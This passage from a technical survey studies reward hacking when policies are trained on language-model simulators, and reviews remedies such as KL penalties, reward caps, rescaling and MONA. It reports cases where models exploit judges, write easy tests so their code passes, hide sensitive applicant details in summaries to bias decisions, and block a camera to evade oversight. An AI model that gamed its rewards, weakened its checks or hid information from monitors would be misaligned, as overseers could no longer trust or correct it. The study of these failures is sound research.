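The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured errors differently. If Coste and colleagues' gold model and the smaller models were all biased toward long answers, comparing them would not reveal that bias as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments as training data for two of their tasks and looked for specific faults in the outputs.

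Nobody appears to have trained a policy with a penalty for disagreement among several language-model consequence simulators. The results on pretraining suggest using models from different developers, although those may still share errors.

### Running the uncertain cases

A single simulator's uncertainty can also help an agent decide when to rely on its predictions. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what a machine-learning program will print when it runs, including error messages and its final score. The predicted output matched the real one for 78% of new programs. The model first predicts whether the run will end cleanly or with a particular type of error, and the probability of the most likely ending serves as its confidence. An agent searching for good programs uses the prediction when confidence is high and usually runs the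 program when confidence is low. This agent outperformed one without a simulator by up to 22% and spent less time on real runs.

One version of the search adds a bonus for uncertainty, the opposite of a disagreement penalty. This is reasonable in a search because the agent usually runs programs whose predicted scores are uncertain, and always runs a program with a new best predicted score. If a policy were trained on predictions alone, the same bonus would reward outputs that make the simulator's predictions uncertain.

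This safeguard misses confident errors. The confidence value applies to the predicted ending, so the model can assign high confidence to the prediction that a program will finish and still predict too high a score.

### Stopping early and staying close

Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, a policy that stops training at $x$ times the best distance from its starting point keeps a share $x(1 - \log x)$ of the peak improvement, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Stopping at half the best distance keeps 85% of the peak improvement, while stopping at twice the best distance keeps 61%, so it is safer to stop too early than too late.

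The peak is hard to locate because the simulated reward keeps rising after it. The best time to stop also depends on the simulator. By step 40, Lin and colleagues' calibrated policy had an average gain of 10.9 on left-to-right models. Stopping then would have given up a quarter of the improvement it reached by step 96 on those models, and 43% on diffusion models.

A stronger KL penalty has a similar drawback. Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 holds the reassuring phrase at 4.3% instead of 80%, but it also holds back a real improvement that starts at 1% and is worth 0.3 by the same amount. The average benefit from that improvement falls from 0.24 to 0.01.

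Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a formula that could help in choosing $\beta$ before training. In the notation used here, the change in true outcome under the best penalized policy is

$$\Delta V = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\!\left(V,\ \frac{e^{R/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[e^{R/\beta}]}\right).$$

Both the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's outputs, so a developer with simulated rewards and true outcomes for a sample of these outputs could estimate $\Delta V$ for several values of $\beta$ and pick the best.

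The estimate is least reliable for rare exploits. A phrase that appears in 1% of outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a phrase that appears once in a million outputs will almost certainly be absent. Training produces far more outputs than anyone would check in advance, so the policy can find phrases that were not in the sample.

The formula also describes the best possible policy, the one with the highest reward at a given KL divergence. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on safety and summarization, best-of-n selection came close to that maximum. The common training methods PPO, DPO and GRPO (which compares each score with its group's average) got clearly less reward. The KL divergence is therefore only a rough guide to how much reward, real or false, a trained policy has gained.

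### Capping the reward

A cap on the reward limits what an output can gain from a huge prediction error, but not from a moderate one. Lin and colleagues clipped predicted gains in every version of their experiment, but the predictions for the overrated NanoChat change were well below the limit, so clipping did not affect them.

Caps work better when developers know how high a score can get without exploiting the judge. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to write the message a particular person would have written. A judge model compares the simulator's message with the person's real one and rates the pair from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the simulated message is much more likely to be the human one. In preliminary runs, the simulator exploited the judge by writing messages that seemed more human than the real ones. The researchers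 therefore gave no extra reward for ratings above 5.

A perfect imitation should get about 4, since the judge would have no reason to prefer either message. The cap allows slight exaggeration, between 4 and 5, but removes the incentive to go further. Few tasks have such a natural ceiling. For example, a low cap on the predicted gain from a research proposal would also stop training from distinguishing good proposals from excellent ones.

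### Training the simulated user

Developers can also retrain the simulator itself. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* tests this on conversations in which an assistant either edits a document for a user who gives vague instructions or helps a user with a mathematics problem. The reward depends on how much the final document overlaps with a reference text, or on whether the final answer is correct, so the assistant can't earn it just by pleasing the user.

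The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter assistant with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had only prompted to play the user. They then repeated the training after fine-tuning the simulated user on recorded conversations. They trained a third assistant on fixed conversation histories, without a simulated user.

| Assistant | Editing score | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
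| Before training | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulated user made the assistant worse at editing and lengthened its conversations from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens. Fine-tuning the simulated user fixed this, but the resulting assistant was hardly better at editing than the one trained on fixed histories. In mathematics, the 2.2-point difference between the assistants trained with the two simulated users is within the variation across the three repetitions.

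The main text describes the fine-tuning data as real human conversations, but according to the appendix, a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the user's messages. The same model played the user in the final test. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant does better when the simulated user in training resembles the one in the test, but it can't show whether either resembles a person. Suh and colleagues' test with real people is much better evidence that realism helps.

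*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* also proves that, over $H$ turns, a policy's simulated and real values differ by at most

$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one turn and $\delta_i$ the simulated user's average error at turn $i$. An early error counts more because it affects every later turn. If the error is the same at each of seven turns, the bound is $28\,\delta R_{\max}$.

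Each $\delta_i$ is an average over the current policy's conversations with real users. The researchers fine-tuned the simulated user on the untrained assistant's conversations and then froze it. Its error could be small on those conversations and much larger on wording that the assistant learned later, where exploitation would occur.

Wang and colleagues trained their simulator on real people's messages, from chats with AI models and from Reddit discussions. They then showed 360 people pairs of one real and one simulated message and asked them to pick the real one. For chats, participants picked the simulated message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only learned to copy examples. For Reddit, the figures were 50% and 41%. The method makes simulated messages more convincing, but a simulated user must also react correctly to bad advice, because an assistant could still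 easily exploit one that writes like a person but accepts every claim.

Such a simulator can also learn the weaknesses of its judge, as Gandhi and colleagues' dialogue model did, and an assistant trained with it would inherit the resulting flaws.

### Rescaling the predictions

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, leave the simulator unchanged and correct its scores. Their method, WMRL, trains agents to write programs for public machine-learning contests on Kaggle. The simulator is a frozen copy of the agent's base model. It predicts what would happen if the program ran, and the agent's reward is the resulting leaderboard percentile.

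At each training step, the agent produces eight groups of eight attempts, with each group working on one task. WMRL carries out the attempts of at least one group for real and collects pairs of predicted and real scores, $(\hat r_j, r_j)$. It then finds the mapping $f$ that minimizes

$$\sum_j \big(f(\hat r_j) - r_j\big)^2$$

among all mappings that never turn a higher prediction into a lower score. The first fit comes after 200 pairs, and WMRL refits the mapping after every 64 new ones, or about every eight steps if one group per step is real. Every predicted score passes through the latest mapping before training uses it.

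WMRL also gives extra weight to the groups with real scores, and increases that weight when the rescaled predictions become less accurate. The table shows the 9-billion-parameter agent's average leaderboard percentile on two sets of tasks it hadn't trained on.

| Rewards in training | MLE-Dojo tasks | DSBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Predicted only | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predicted and real, uncorrected | 16.8 | 29.5 |
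| Predicted and real, rescaled | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| Predicted and real, rescaled and weighted (WMRL) | 21.6 | 32.8 |
| Real only | 18.8 | 31.2 |

The methods ranked in the same order with a 4-billion-parameter agent. Training on the simulator's predictions alone clearly helped, so these agents didn't exploit the simulator badly enough to cancel their progress. Mixing in real scores without the rescaling added little, and the rescaling accounts for much of the further gain.

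WMRL also beat training on real results alone, while using 349 GPU-hours instead of 1,174. The better performance is surprising, since the predictions are at best estimates of the real scores, and it could be partly luck.

An order-preserving mapping from predicted to real scores can't correct a wrong ranking. Suppose the simulator predicts 0.8 for program A and 0.5 for program B, but their real scores are 0.3 and 0.6. The mapping must give A a score at least as high as B's. The best fit to these two results gives both programs 0.45, the average of their real scores. Training on the mapped scores then favors neither program, even though B is better.

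Even with more data, the mapping may not remove the advantage. It depends only on the predicted score, so two programs with the same prediction always get the same reward. Suppose nine out of ten programs with a prediction of 0.8 really score 0.8, and the tenth scores 0.3 but contains a trick that raises its prediction. The average real score is 0.75, so the mapping turns 0.8 into 0.75, and the program with the trick still gets far more reward than its real score of 0.3. If more programs use the trick, the average falls, and the good programs with the same prediction lose reward too.

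Yang and colleagues prove that the harm from the simulator's bias shrinks toward zero as training continues. But the proof assumes that the bias depends only on a program's true score and never reverses the programs' true order. Two equally good programs would then get the same average prediction, however they were written. This assumption rules out the exploits that matter most here, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

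The extra weight on real results can help, because B gets the higher real score. Yang and colleagues argue that the method resembles training on real results when the simulator is unreliable. But they limit a real group's weight to four times that of a predicted one. With one real group out of eight, real results supply at most 4/11 (36%) of the total weight, and the simulator supplies the rest. Lin and colleagues add real results to the simulator's prompt, which can change how it ranks new proposals.

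### Rewarding foreseeable merit

The last remedy stops paying the policy for what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for every reward that follows it. In MONA, an action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, so training maximizes

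$$r(s_t, a_t) + A(s_t, a_t)$$

separately for each step. The approval $A$ reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be in the long run. The policy can still learn plans with distant benefits, but only if the overseer can recognize their value in advance.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. In the second, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries, with a reward that favored biased decisions. Ordinary training taught it to hide the applicant's sensitive details in the summary so that it could use them in the decision. In the third, a simple agent in a grid world learned to block a camera so that it could push more boxes into a hole than its designers wanted. MONA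 prevented all three behaviors.

A policy trained this way can't discover a strategy whose value is apparent only from its results, and it will plan poorly if the overseer has poor foresight. It also tends to earn less of the measured reward, although in these settings the missing reward came from exploits.

None of the three settings had a language model predicting consequences, but the method would address one of the problems with long rollouts. For example, the shopping assistant's remark about low stock raised later ratings because it led fewer customers to ask about the resolution. Under this method, the remark would get no credit for those ratings, and an overseer who saw that it discouraged questions could disapprove of it.

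MONA does not prevent exploits within a single step. An assistant can still win approval with a false claim that the overseer can't check, as it did when Liang and colleagues' evaluator rated advice immediately. MONA deliberately gives up the information that hindsight simulation adds, so it suits actions that an overseer can judge well in advance, such as writing a set of software tests. To judge a claim about a television's resolution, the overseer would need the product table. The overseer could consult a simulator for a forecast before approving an action, but then the policy could again earn reward by exploiting the simulator's errors.
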